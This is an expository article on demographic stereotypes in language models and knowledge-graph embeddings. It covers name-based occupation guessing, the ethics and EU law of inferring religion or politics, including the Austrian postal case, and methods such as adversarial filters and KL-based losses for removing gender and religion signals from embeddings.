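Large language models can guess facts about people without a knowledge base. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) removed the names and pronouns from biographies, inserted each of 470 first names in turn, and asked four small models for the person's occupation. Because only the name changed, differences between real men and women could not affect the result, although they can in Schwertmann and colleagues' comparison.

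With Llama 3.1 8B, the more strongly a name was associated with women, the more often the model recognised a dietitian (a correlation of 0.68) and the less often it recognised a pastor (−0.55). Given the same biography of a pastor, the model answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan but "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. The experiment shows that the name influences the guess, but not that the model exaggerates real gender differences, because a model that used the exact share of women among pastors would also treat a woman's name as evidence against the job.

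An and colleagues also measured how female each name was in a model's internal vectors. Across occupations, this measure correlated only moderately with the bias in the guesses (0.61 and 0.76 for two of the models). It missed a bias for nurses and showed one for physicians that the guesses didn't have. So measures on vectors are an imperfect substitute for measures on predictions in language models too.

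To detect exaggeration, researchers need the real rates. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the theory of Bordalo and colleagues to American politics. They asked six models where each party stands on ten issues, and compared the answers with what the parties' own supporters had told a national survey. Their formula is

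believed position = real position + γ × (real position − other party's real position)

If γ is 0, the belief is accurate. The average γ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. If Republicans really averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5, people would place Republicans at 4.9 and the models would place them between 5.1 and 6.2.

The size of γ varied a good deal between issues, and on a questionnaire about moral values it was smaller and negative for one model. The question was also about the party, whose official position may well be more extreme than its supporters' views. But the survey respondents answered the same question, so their answers can still be compared with the models' answers.

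*When Synthetic Users Fail* found that language models overstate how far politics explains people's attitudes. It also compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. The table predicted individual Americans' answers correctly 58.9% of the time, and none of the four language models did better. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the models did 14 to 22 percentage points worse than the table when they had to give a single answer. They also exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four.

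Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstated the role of group membership more than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in both surveys. Larger models did better in *Necessary for What?* (2026), which tested whether simulated people reproduce the group differences found in real surveys. In each of five model families, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the differences in an American panel. The two results are compatible, since a model can get the direction of a difference right and still make it too large.

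Some tests find the opposite of a familiar stereotype. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked GPT to describe the likely writer of each of 40 phrases. It attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to women more often than stereotypically feminine phrases to men. For example, it always attributed a misspelt sentence about loving football and practising with a cousin to a female writer. Fulgu and Capraro suggest that this reflects society's effort to bring women into male fields, which is stronger than any similar effort for men.

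The knowledge bases that language models write are just as hard to predict. GPTKB is a series of them, built by asking a model for facts about one subject after another:

- The first version, which *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* describes, lists 15,000 women and 8,000 men.
- *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) counts 196,000 women and 168,000 men in version 1.5.
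- *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports 34,000 women and 70,000 men in version 2.0.

The share of women fell from about 65% to 33%, close to Wikidata's 29%. These counts include only people whose gender the model stated, which was fewer than one in ten in the first version. If the model stated gender mainly for women, the counts would overstate their share, just as selective recording by Wikidata's editors overstated the share of gay people. The geographical skew is more stable, and version 2.0 has 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China.

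The result of such a test can also depend on how the model learns which group a person belongs to. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of the same group changed models' behaviour in different ways, and that the effect of dialect differed most from the others. A name or a dialect conveys more than group membership, so a test that uses names may give different results from one that uses dialect. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, put stereotypical cues in artificial conversations and found that models inferred the user's group from them. For some groups, the models maintained that inference even after the user had stated a different identity.

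## What harm can the guesses do, and which of them are legitimate?

Kraft and Usbeck distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities and resources, for example when an employer rejects an applicant. Representational harm includes insulting a group, misrepresenting it or leaving it out altogether. Studies of knowledge-base models have measured many skewed predictions, but hardly any have identified a person who lost something because of one. How much is known about the harm depends on how people use the guesses.

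### Filling blanks and checking claims

If software guesses a living woman's religion and enters it in her record, a wrong guess gives readers false information about her, and a correct one may reveal something she had kept private. This harm has been argued for knowledge bases but not demonstrated. The closest measured case is a commercial voter file that undercounted Black voters in North Carolina.

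A guess can also undermine the purpose of the knowledge base. In an interview about Kraft and Usbeck's survey, Kraft explains that a language model may write "Barack Obama's wife Hillary" because the words sound likely, and that developers supply triples from a knowledge base to correct such mistakes. If some of those triples are also guesses based on what is likely, developers can't rely on them to correct the model.

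The second use is checking new claims before they enter the knowledge base. Fisher and colleagues argue that a biased model would make software less likely to accept that a woman is a politician than that a man is. They do not test this, but Google has built a system with the necessary parts. Its Knowledge Vault combined evidence extracted from web pages with prior expectations learned from existing facts, which Ilievski and colleagues compare to their own profiles. The rule for combining the two is

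odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

In an invented example, a model gives a man a 5% chance of being a banker and a woman 1%, and a web page provides evidence that multiplies the odds for each by 50. The man's chance rises to 72% and the woman's to 34%. If the software accepts claims above 50%, it accepts his and rejects hers. To reach 50%, she would need evidence about five times as strong as he would.

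If these numbers are right, the software has calculated correctly, and when claims about women have this much evidence, about two thirds of them are false. But the other third correctly identify women as bankers, and the software rejects those too. The knowledge base then lists too few women bankers, which lowers the model's estimate of how likely the next woman is to be a banker. Ilievski and colleagues point out that Google had not released the system's code or output, so outsiders could not check whether any of this happened.

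### Embeddings inside other systems

Developers also use the embeddings as input to other software, including language models. Fisher and colleagues warn that a bias in the embeddings could spread to every task the software performs. They base this warning on an analogy with word embeddings, whose biases other researchers had found to cause mistakes in translation and in working out whom a pronoun refers to.

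Kraft and Usbeck add that good embeddings are expensive to train, so developers train them once and reuse them for years, along with any bias. But they also cite a finding that the bias of a finished system may be independent of the bias measured in its embeddings. We therefore can't use a high bias score for "banker" to predict how a question-answering system built on those embeddings will treat women who work in banks.

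ConceptNet, a knowledge base of common-sense statements rather than facts about individuals, provides more direct evidence of representational harm. Kraft and Usbeck describe a study by Mehrabi and colleagues that turned ConceptNet's triples into sentences and used classifiers to rate them as positive, negative or neutral. Several entries related to Islam were rated negative, while those for Christians and Hindus were more mixed. The study found no significant difference between the sexes.

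### Which John Smith?

Ilievski and colleagues tested a fourth use in 2020, telling apart people who share a name. One news report mentions a John Smith who drives a truck in Texas, and another mentions a John Smith who has just graduated from Harvard. The two descriptions don't contradict each other, but most readers will assume these are different men. The researchers wanted to know whether profiles learned from Wikidata would help software make such judgements about people who aren't in any knowledge base.

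The data came from news reports of gun violence in the United States. The full set had 4,479 reports of 2,261 incidents, involving 5,408 people. For a smaller set of 457 reports and 472 people, two linguistics students spent a day a week for three months marking any information about nine further attributes, such as education, religion, ethnicity and past convictions.

The software had to sort the mentions into clusters, one per person. The real names made this too easy because the 472 people had 456 different names, so the researchers also made harder versions. They changed every first name to John in one version, every surname to Smith in another, and every full name to John Smith in a third.

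They compared two rules for people with the same name:

- The strict rule treats two descriptions as the same person only if every attribute matches, so it separates them if one report gives an age and the other doesn't.
- The lenient rule treats them as the same person unless some attribute conflicts, so a blank is compatible with anything.

The autoencoder then filled in the blanks, keeping a guess only if its probability exceeded a threshold. The score is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect sorting and about 0 for a random one. These are some of the results when software, rather than people, extracted the facts from the reports:

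| | Small set | Full set | Small set, all called John | Full set, all called John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 0.988 | 0.933 | 0.413 | 0.197 |
| Strict rule | 0.609 | 0.780 | 0.385 | 0.212 |
| Strict rule, guesses above 51% | 0.693 | 0.848 | 0.401 | 0.215 |
| Lenient rule | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.506 | 0.229 |
| Lenient rule, guesses above 99% | 0.943 | 0.916 | 0.502 | 0.235 |
| Lenient rule, guesses above 51% | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.410 | 0.210 |

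The profiles improved the strict rule's score in every case in this table, most of all with real names. They lowered the lenient rule's score on the small set, and the score fell further as the software kept more guesses. On the full set, a few very confident guesses helped the lenient rule slightly. With real names, no combination of rule and profile beat using the name alone.

Much of this follows from how the two rules work. A profile depends only on the known facts, so two descriptions with the same known facts receive the same guesses and still match. Under the strict rule, guesses can therefore only add matches, which helps because that rule usually errs by splitting one person into several. Under the lenient rule, existing conflicts remain and guesses can only add new ones. If one report gives a man's age and another only his ethnicity, the autoencoder may guess a different occupation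 from each, and the software will treat them as different men.

Native language, occupation and political party never came from the reports in this test, so their values were always guesses. A party guessed from a man's age and gender adds no evidence about him beyond his age and gender. It can help only by indicating whether the facts in one report fit those in another, as with the truck driver and the graduate.

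Ilievski and colleagues also tried a third method, which compared full probabilities instead of single guesses. On the small sets with real names, it did best when they set it to merge everybody with the same name, which amounts to ignoring the profiles.

Poor extraction explains some of the weak results. The software found only 12% of the stated religions and none of the stated ethnicities, so the autoencoder often had few facts to work with. But the profiles didn't help even when extraction was perfect. On the full set with everyone called John, the strict rule scored 0.466 without profiles and between 0.313 and 0.384 with them. Part of this drop may come from information lost when Ilievski and colleagues had to convert the facts into coarser categories to match Wikidata.

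Ilievski and colleagues also think Wikidata was the wrong place to learn what to expect of people in reports of local shootings, and they suggest learning it from gun-violence data instead. Politicians and actors are typical of Wikidata but seldom appear in these reports. People in Wikidata are also unusually well educated, and most of them died of natural causes.

A mistake in this task could be serious, because treating two people as one can attach one man's conviction to another man's name. The experiment does not show whether such mistakes harmed anyone or affected some groups more than others. The benefit it found was small, which weakens the argument that such guesses are worth their risks.

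### The case for guessing

Ilievski and colleagues base their case on the fact that writers leave information out. They write that people consider themselves "entitled to fill knowledge gaps with their expectations" until something contradicts them. They leave the ethics "for other venues", but warn that removing signals such as gender makes embeddings much less useful for interpreting text.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives a more general defence in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argues that nobody can decide anything without generalising, and that evidence that seems specific to one person is often statistical too. For instance, an employer trusts an applicant's test score because people with similar scores have tended to do well in the job.

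A good estimate also makes fewer mistakes than a poor one. In the made-up party table, guessing party A for everybody is wrong for 45 of the 100 people, while guessing A for speakers of X and B for speakers of Y is wrong for 25.

This comparison assumes that someone has to answer. A reader has to picture the people in a news story somehow to understand it, and a doctor may have to treat a patient before the test results arrive. But a knowledge base can leave a living person's record blank, so the fair comparison is between a guess and a blank, which is never false.

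### Who bears the mistakes

In the party table, the method is wrong about all 25 people who differ from most speakers of their language and right about everyone else. Overall accuracy hides this because these people are a minority by definition.

Economists have studied the same problem in hiring under the name of statistical discrimination. In a model that Edmund Phelps published in 1972, an employer sees an applicant's test score but knows that it is an imperfect measure of ability. The best estimate is then a weighted average:

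estimated ability = r × test score + (1 − r) × average ability in the applicant's group

r is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. With r = 0.5, two applicants who both score 80 get estimates of 75 and 70 if their groups average 70 and 60. The employer need not dislike either group, and the estimates are right on average, but the second applicant has to score 90 to get the same estimate as the first. A more reliable test would reduce the difference, so better evidence about the individual is one remedy.

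Such estimates can also be self-fulfilling. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that if employers expect less of a group, its members have less reason to pay for training, and the group may end up as unqualified as the employers assumed. A guess stored in a knowledge base reinforces itself faster because the next model learns from it, and nobody has to change their behaviour. In the party table, the 75% tendency rose to 87.5% after one round of filling in blanks.

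### Can an accurate belief wrong someone?

These objections concern mistakes and their consequences. Some philosophers argue that a belief about a person can wrong that person even if it is true and the believer never acts on it. Rima Basu gives the example of a waiter who knows the statistics on tipping and concludes that a black diner will tip badly. The diner does tip badly, but Basu thinks the diner still has a complaint, because we owe it to people not to make up our minds about them in this way.

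One defence of this view is that the moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs, which philosophers call moral encroachment. A standard example is the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at a Washington club in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the other black men she had seen at the club may well have been staff, so her guess may have fitted the base rates there. But the mistake humiliated him and did her no harm, so on the encroachment view she needed better evidence than a base rate.

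Critics reply that belief should depend only on evidence. If the evidence supports a conclusion, they say, refusing to draw it because it is unwelcome is irrational, however good the motive. Georgi Gardiner argues that we don't need moral encroachment to explain what is wrong in these cases, because people who jump from a statistic to a conclusion about one man have usually gone beyond their evidence.

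Renée Bolinger's work suggests how the two sides might be reconciled. She distinguishes being highly confident of something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled and reasoning from there. Someone may reasonably be 75% confident that a speaker of X supports party A and still have no right to treat it as settled.

A knowledge-base model can keep a probability separate from a flat claim about a person. A profile of "75% A, 25% B" leaves open the possibility that the person is an exception. Storing only the triple (person, political party, A) removes that possibility, and someone who reads it later can't tell that it began as a guess. A model has no beliefs in the sense these philosophers have in mind, so it is odd to say that it wrongs anyone. The complaint would be against the people who store its best guess as a fact, or who act on it.

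### Nationality and language, ethnicity and occupation

Few people would object if software guessed that a Brazilian speaks Portuguese, but many would if it guessed that a man is a banker because he is Jewish. The principle that separates the two guesses is hard to state.

Neither the strength of a correlation nor the sensitivity of the attribute is enough to determine which guesses are legitimate. Strength helps in some cases, since nearly all Brazilians speak Portuguese but very few Jewish people are bankers. Yet most nurses in Wikidata are women, and many users would probably still want a model to treat "nurse" as neutral. Religion is a sensitive attribute, but nobody minds the inference that a Catholic priest is Catholic.

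Another possible test is whether the guess concerns something people choose. Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means paying attention to how they have shaped their own lives and respecting their ability to decide for themselves. People don't choose their first language, but they do to some extent choose their occupation, religion and party. Guessing those choices from ancestry treats them as if ancestry had determined them. The test explains the contrast between the Brazilian and the banker fairly well, but it doesn't explain why many Asian Americans resent the assumption that English is not their first language, since they didn't choose that either.

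The history of the guess helps explain that resentment. People have long used it to suggest that Asian Americans don't really belong in the country, just as antisemites have used the image of the Jewish banker. An ethnic group may also be linked to a job because other jobs were closed to its members. Expecting a Brazilian to speak Portuguese usually has no such history.

Even the guess that a Brazilian speaks Portuguese can do harm, depending on how it is used. If a translation service offers a Brazilian visitor Portuguese, the visitor can change the setting. But if an employer rejects a Brazilian applicant on the assumption that she speaks poor English, she may never learn why. Both infer language from nationality, but the employer's mistake does more harm and is harder to correct. A rule based only on which attributes a guess links, such as nationality and language, will therefore misclassify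 some cases, although such a rule is easier to build into software.

Fisher and colleagues also let the model's users decide which associations are legitimate, because the answer depends on the application. Kraft and Usbeck are stricter, concluding that knowledge graphs may serve as sources of historical facts but "do not qualify for inference regarding various human attributes". Their reasons, unrepresentative records and inherited inequality, are strong objections to guessing a person's occupation but much weaker objections to guessing a Brazilian's language. A ban on all inference about people would therefore be broader than the evidence supports.

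### What European law says about guessed religion and politics

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Gender, nationality, language and occupation are not on the list. The article therefore covers using ethnicity to guess an occupation, but it doesn't normally cover guessing a language from a nationality or an occupation from gender. An employer who acts on a guess based on gender may still break equality law.

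The article also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a Lithuanian case that publishing the name of an official's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation from it.

A dispute in Austria concerns guesses almost exactly like those a profiling model makes. The postal company Österreichische Post began collecting information on Austrians' political affinities in 2017, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023). An algorithm used socio-demographic criteria to define target groups for advertising, which let the company infer that a particular citizen had a high affinity with a particular party. The company did not pass the data on to anyone, but one man who had not consented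 sued for €1,000. He said that being linked to the party had caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure.

In the Austrian proceedings, the company drew a similar distinction between a group's profile and a fact about one of its members. According to a court text reproduced by JUSLINE, it argued that a party affinity was an average for a marketing group and did not describe any individual in it. The company said the affinity was therefore not personal data, let alone sensitive data.

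The authorities did not accept this. According to a ruling of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the data-protection regulator classed the affinities as sensitive data and ordered the company to stop processing them at once and delete them within two weeks. An appeal later changed part of the order. According to a further ruling of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2024), a lower court held that an estimate about a person is personal data whether or not it is correct, so an uncertain guess would still fall under the law.

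The Verwaltungsgerichtshof records that the lower court also thought a higher court needed to rule on whether estimates of political interest are sensitive data if they are calculated from averages. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof dealt with a fine over party affinities. Its *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), an official summary of one point in the decision, states that the company had wrongly concluded that the affinities were not personal data, and had therefore never checked whether Article 9 applied. The court did not clear the company of gross negligence, but it held that consulting its own data-protection staff and the departments concerned should count in the company's favour when the fine was set.

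European law also distinguishes unlawful guesses from harmful ones. In the case of the man who claimed €1,000, the Court of Justice held that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant has to show that the infringement caused actual damage, but the damage can be purely emotional and need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

An EU regulation that took effect on 10 October 2025 sets stricter rules for using such guesses in political advertising. It bans some kinds of online targeting and requires the rest to be documented and disclosed (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, *Strengere Regeln für personalisierte politische Werbung im Internet*, 2025). One ban stops advertisers from using the sensitive data in Article 9 to profile people for online political advertising.

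How the GDPR applies to a knowledge base depends largely on who is in it and where the facts came from. The GDPR does not protect the dead, who make up a large part of Wikidata. It also has an exception for sensitive information that people have clearly made public themselves. This probably covers a senator's faith if she talks about it in speeches. The exception is hard to apply if she has never mentioned her faith and a model infers it from her birthplace and party, even if the guess is correct.

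## Can the stereotypes be removed?

If a model associates "banker" with men because the records list few women bankers, the most direct remedy is to change the records. Other remedies change how the model learns from the records or correct its predictions afterwards. Most of these remedies reduce what they were designed to reduce, but that is often how easily a probe can recover someone's gender, which is different from how strongly the model associates an occupation with men.

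### Adding facts and deleting them

Radstok and colleagues think that experts should correct the data rather than the model. They argue that a model trained to hide gender hides it only from the detector used in training, and that a stronger detector may still find it. When they added real women to the data, the predictions changed greatly, but often too much. In one case, women made up 92% of TransE's list of footballers.

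A knowledge base can also contain too few real women to balance the data. None of the 225 sports managers in the part of DBpedia used in the study was a woman. The enlarged data had 31 women and 188 men, presumably because the full DBpedia contained few more women in that job.

They had first tried to make artificial women with SMOTE, a standard technique that creates new examples at points between existing ones. SMOTE needs numbers, so they applied it to the embeddings. The predictions stayed unbalanced. Radstok and colleagues suspect this was because the artificial women's embeddings fell among those of the real women. In the earlier two-dimensional example, women have a negative first number, so any point between two women does too. An artificial woman banker made this way would be just as far from "banker" as the real women are.

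Du and colleagues invented people in the training data instead. If an occupation had M men and F women, and the men were in the majority, they added (M − F)/2 dummy women, up to a limit of 10,000. Each dummy had two facts, a gender and the occupation. They then retrained TransE and measured the group bias again, with positive values meaning that the occupation fits men better:

| Occupation | Before | After | Reduction |
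|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.073 | 0.043 | 41% |
| Physicist | 0.022 | 0.002 | 90% |
| Actor | −0.077 | −0.065 | 15% |
| Nurse | −0.098 | −0.092 | 7% |

For nurses, the formula adds 215 dummy men to the 36 real ones, a sevenfold increase, yet the bias barely changed. Either the shortage of men explains little of the bias, or a dummy with two facts is a poor substitute for data on a real man.

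A developer can keep such dummy entries out of the public knowledge base by adding them only to the training copy. But some imbalances can't be corrected by adding real people. For example, no woman has been president of the United States. Fisher and colleagues point out that a developer would have to invent women presidents, which distorts the data, or delete the men, which destroys much of it.

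Du and colleagues also suggest deleting the triples they identified as the most influential. Their retraining tests showed that this reduces an occupation's bias. But most of these triples are true statements of who holds which job, so deleting them removes facts that a user may want from the model. Du and colleagues did not report how either remedy affected the accuracy of link prediction, and they present both as illustrations, not as the best available methods.

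### Subtracting the gender direction

A developer can also edit the vectors after training. Let g be the direction from "female" to "male", scaled to length 1. The following formula removes the part of a person's vector that lies along it:

person′ = person − (person · g) g

In the two-dimensional example, the man at (0.2, 0) and the woman at (−0.2, 0) both move to (0, 0), and each then scores 0.6 for both "banker" and "nurse". Bourli proposed this kind of correction for knowledge-base embeddings. *EXTRACT* (2023) used linear projections to make the removal easy to inspect, and applied them to film ratings and a graph of academic citations.

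Subtracting the gender direction from every occupation's vector can remove the measured bias without removing the stereotypes. In dot-product TransE, the nudge score of an occupation p is α (male − female) · p, so the subtraction makes every score exactly zero, even if other parts of the vectors still separate women from men. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found the same problem in word embeddings in 2019. After a similar correction, "nurse" was no closer to female words than to male ones, but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a classifier could still tell which words had originally been closer to female words.

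### Filter networks

*Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (Bose and Hamilton, 2019) starts from a hypothetical film website where users can press a button to have their gender ignored. A user who presses it expects the same recommendations as someone of another gender with the same tastes.

To provide this, they pass each person's vector through a filter, a small neural network that returns a vector of the same length. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the person's gender from the result. In simplified form, the filter and the embeddings learn by reducing

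loss = link prediction loss + λ log D

where D is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true gender. The discriminator learns by increasing D, and the two sides take turns. In theory, nothing about gender remains if λ is large enough. But a filter that returned the same vector for everybody would also achieve this, so in practice λ sets how much accuracy the developer gives up.

Each sensitive attribute has its own filter. If a user wants the system to ignore both age and gender, it averages the outputs of the two filters. Training uses random combinations of attributes so that the filters also work in combinations that training did not include.

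The main tests used data about people, though not knowledge-base facts. One used MovieLens, a set of a million film ratings from 6,040 users. Bose and Hamilton report that the AUC of a new probe for gender fell from 0.71 to 0.51. AUC here is the chance that the probe rates a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman, so 0.5 is guessing. The typical error in the predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01 stars, an increase of 17%, although they describe the loss of accuracy as roughly 10%. They also compared the model's predicted ratings for men and women on each film, and found that the gap had shrunk sharply. This comparison is better evidence than a probe because it concerns the predictions themselves.

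Bose and Hamilton's test on Freebase is of little use for judging whether social stereotypes can be removed, because its "sensitive" attributes were types of entity, such as "award nominee", and not gender or religion. Probes could still recover these attributes after filtering, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.81, and the average rank of the right answer in link prediction worsened from 285 to 542. Bose and Hamilton did not find this surprising, since an entity's type is relevant to most facts about it.

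Arduini and colleagues tested a simpler filter on Americans in DBpedia. Instead of preserving link prediction, it tries to change each vector as little as possible, so a developer can apply it to finished vectors without going back to the triples. These are the accuracies of new classifiers before and after filtering, across two settings of the filter and two lengths of training:

| | Gender | Occupation (44 classes) |
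|---|---|---|
| TransH, before | 67% | 49% |
| TransH, after | 44–54% | 48–49% |
| TransD, before | 68% | 49% |
| TransD, after | 50–51% | 41–44% |

They conclude that the filter removes gender without hurting the prediction of occupation. That is true of TransH, but with TransD, occupation prediction fell by five to eight points. Gender was also hard to recover from these vectors before filtering, so the filter had less to remove than it would in ordinary TransE vectors, where probes recover gender almost perfectly.

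### Equal odds for every gender and religion

In their 2020 paper, Fisher and colleagues do without the extra networks and use the model's own score function as the detector. For each person in a batch, the software scores every common value of a sensitive attribute and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(score(person, religion, v)) / Σ exp(score(person, religion, u))

The sum runs over the M most common religions u. Fisher and colleagues use 30 values for religion, ethnicity and nationality, and two for gender. A further loss then measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

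KL loss = Σ (1/M) log [(1/M) / p(v)]

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is zero when every religion gets 1/M. The total is

loss = ordinary loss + w × KL loss

with a separate weight w for each attribute.

Suppose the man's vector is (0.2, 0), the vectors for "male" and "female" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the vector for the relation "gender" is zero. His scores are then 0.2 for "male" and −0.2 for "female", which gives probabilities of 60% and 40% and a KL loss of 0.02. Moving his vector to (0, 0) makes both probabilities 50% and reduces the loss to zero.

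The records still contain the sensitive triples, and the ordinary loss still trains the vectors for "gender", "male" and "female" to distinguish men from women as well as possible. When the software reduces the KL loss, it holds those vectors fixed and moves only the person's vector, to a position where the fixed vectors can't be used to distinguish men from women. If the sensitive triples were deleted instead, correlated facts would still reveal gender, and nothing in training would counteract them.

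In dot-product TransE, equal scores for the two genders require

(person + gender) · (male − female) = 0

This is one condition on each person's vector, while thirty religions impose up to 29. Fisher and colleagues found that the gap between the true religion and the others narrowed as they raised the weight w to 100, but did not disappear. They chose a weight of 1 for gender and 100 for the other three attributes.

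Developers can choose a target other than equal probabilities. For example, a developer who mainly wants to hide whether someone is religious at all could choose one that balances believers against non-believers.

### Nuns, bankers and attribute vectors

A model that can't use gender will make poor guesses about an opera singer's voice type, and one that can't use nationality will make poor guesses about which languages a person speaks. Fisher and colleagues therefore restore the information in cases the developer has approved.

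They train an attribute vector for each value, such as "male", "female" or "Catholic". The software adds it to the person's vector when it scores an approved triple, and otherwise leaves it out. To see the effect, place the man and the woman at (0, 0), give "male" the attribute vector (0.2, 0) and "female" (−0.2, 0), and put "nun" at (−0.9, 0.3). The relation "occupation" is still (0, 1):

| | Nun (gender allowed) | Banker (gender not allowed) |
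|---|---|---|
| Woman | (−0.2, 1) · (−0.9, 0.3) = 0.48 | (0, 1) · (0.8, 0.6) = 0.60 |
| Man | (0.2, 1) · (−0.9, 0.3) = 0.12 | (0, 1) · (0.8, 0.6) = 0.60 |

To train the attribute vectors, the software copies each sensitive triple under a twin relation. For the copy of (person, religion, Catholic), it adds the attribute vector for "Catholic" to the person's vector, and training raises the copy's score. The twin relations have no use after training, because they predict a religion from a vector that already includes it.

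Fisher and colleagues let the model use certain sensitive attributes for everybody when predicting some relations, such as nationality when predicting the languages a person speaks. They approved 60 such relations in Freebase and 88 in Wikidata. For occupations, they decided case by case. The model may use religion and gender to predict that someone is a nun, but it may not use religion for "banker" or any sensitive attribute for "doctor".

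Wikidata has about 12,000 occupations, too many to label by hand, so Fisher and colleagues wrote rules. The model may use religion to predict an occupation, for example, if the occupation's description contains "religious" or "divine", or if Wikidata classes it as a kind of cleric. Under these rules, 1,411 occupations had at least one approved attribute. Fisher and colleagues say that their list is only an illustration and that users should make their own. The list lets a model use nationality to predict a political party, which not every user would accept.

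The method is of limited practical use for religion. The software can add the vector for "Catholic" only if the person is recorded as Catholic, and Wikidata records no religion for most people. For those people, the method does not help in the approved cases.

### The accuracy figures

Fisher and colleagues measure accuracy by the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each test question, the model ranks the candidate answers, and the score is 1 divided by the rank of the right one. The MRR is the average of these scores:

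MRR = (1/N) Σ 1/rankᵢ

If the right answers to three questions rank first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. A perfect model scores 1. The measure depends mostly on the top of the list, since moving the right answer from first to second place lowers a question's score by 0.5, but moving it from 50th to 100th lowers it by only 0.01.

Here are the results on FB15K, the part of Freebase with about 15,000 entities. The last four columns show how often a probe recovered each attribute, in per cent:

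| | MRR | Gender | Religion | Ethnicity | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent value | – | 76.7 | 29.2 | 14.2 | 59.4 |
| Ordinary TransE | 0.680 | 99.0 | 55.2 | 53.4 | 79.9 |
| Bose and Hamilton, all four filters | 0.426 | 93.4 | 42.3 | 47.2 | 73.6 |
| Fisher and colleagues | 0.679 | 76.7 | 29.1 | 16.6 | 59.4 |

After the new method was applied, the probe did about as well as always guessing the most frequent value, and the MRR hardly changed. The share of questions the model answered correctly on the first attempt fell slightly more, from 55.5% to 53.7%. Filters did worse on every measure and took 533 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 68 for ordinary training and 89 for the new method.

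The comparison with filters was not quite even. Fisher and colleagues tuned the weights for their own method on this data set, but ran the filters with a single low weight of 10, apparently for the same parameter, λ, that Bose and Hamilton had set to 1,000. A higher weight would probably have hidden more and lowered accuracy further. Fisher and colleagues also blame the averaging of filters, because the output of the religion filter may still contain gender. That fits the result for ethnicity, which the probe recovered 39% of the time with only the ethnicity filter and 47% with all four. Combining the filters made no difference for gender, and on MovieLens Bose and Hamilton had found that combined filters hid slightly more than single ones.

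On larger data sets the results are less impressive. FB3M is a part of Freebase with three million entities:

| | MRR before | MRR after | Always the commoner gender | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K | 0.680 | 0.679 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 76.7% |
| FB3M | 0.684 | 0.684 | 77.8% | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| Wikidata | 0.493 | 0.495 | 77.7% | 99.8% | 97.9% |

On Wikidata, the probe still recovered almost everyone's gender. Fisher and colleagues had reused the weights from FB15K because tuning on 283 million triples would have taken too much computation. With the same weights, the probe had also scored 97.9% on FB3M, and its accuracy fell only after they raised the weight for gender from 1 to 100 and the others from 100 to 500. Higher weights might well work on Wikidata too, but nobody knows how much they would reduce the model's accuracy. The unchanged MRR on Wikidata doesn't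 show that gender can be hidden without losing accuracy, because the method hid very little there.

### Hiding gender and removing a stereotype

Even on FB15K, these figures do not show how strongly the model still associates "banker" with men. Fisher and colleagues do not report their earlier bias score for the corrected vectors, or compare the occupations the model predicts for men and women.

A probe can still detect gender when gender has almost no effect on the model's guesses. Suppose training moves the man in the two-dimensional example to (0.01, 0) and the woman to (−0.01, 0). A probe can rescale these coordinates and still identify both correctly, but their scores for "banker" would differ by only 0.016 instead of 0.32. Something like this may have happened on Wikidata, where the average gap between the scores for a person's true gender and the other gender fell from 2.06 to 0.49,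 while the probe did almost as well as before. The remaining difference would matter again if the vector for "banker" grew long enough to compensate, and training for accuracy favors such growth.

A probe can also fail to detect information that remains. About 77% of the people in FB15K whose gender is known are men. If a probe assigned one person a 10% chance of being a woman and another a 40% chance, it would still classify both as male, and its accuracy would not rise above 76.7%. The AUC that Bose and Hamilton used would reflect the difference between those probabilities.

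The MRR can also hide worse predictions about occupations, because it averages over all the test questions, including those about films, places and sports teams. If 3% of the questions concerned occupations and the MRR for those fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the overall MRR would drop by only 0.006. Fisher and colleagues give no separate figure for occupations.

### Does a model need these signals?

Ilievski and colleagues warned that removing signals such as gender makes embeddings much less useful for interpreting text. The results on FB15K suggest that this is not true in general. One model filled in missing facts almost as well as a standard model, even though a probe could not distinguish it from a model with no information about gender, religion or nationality.

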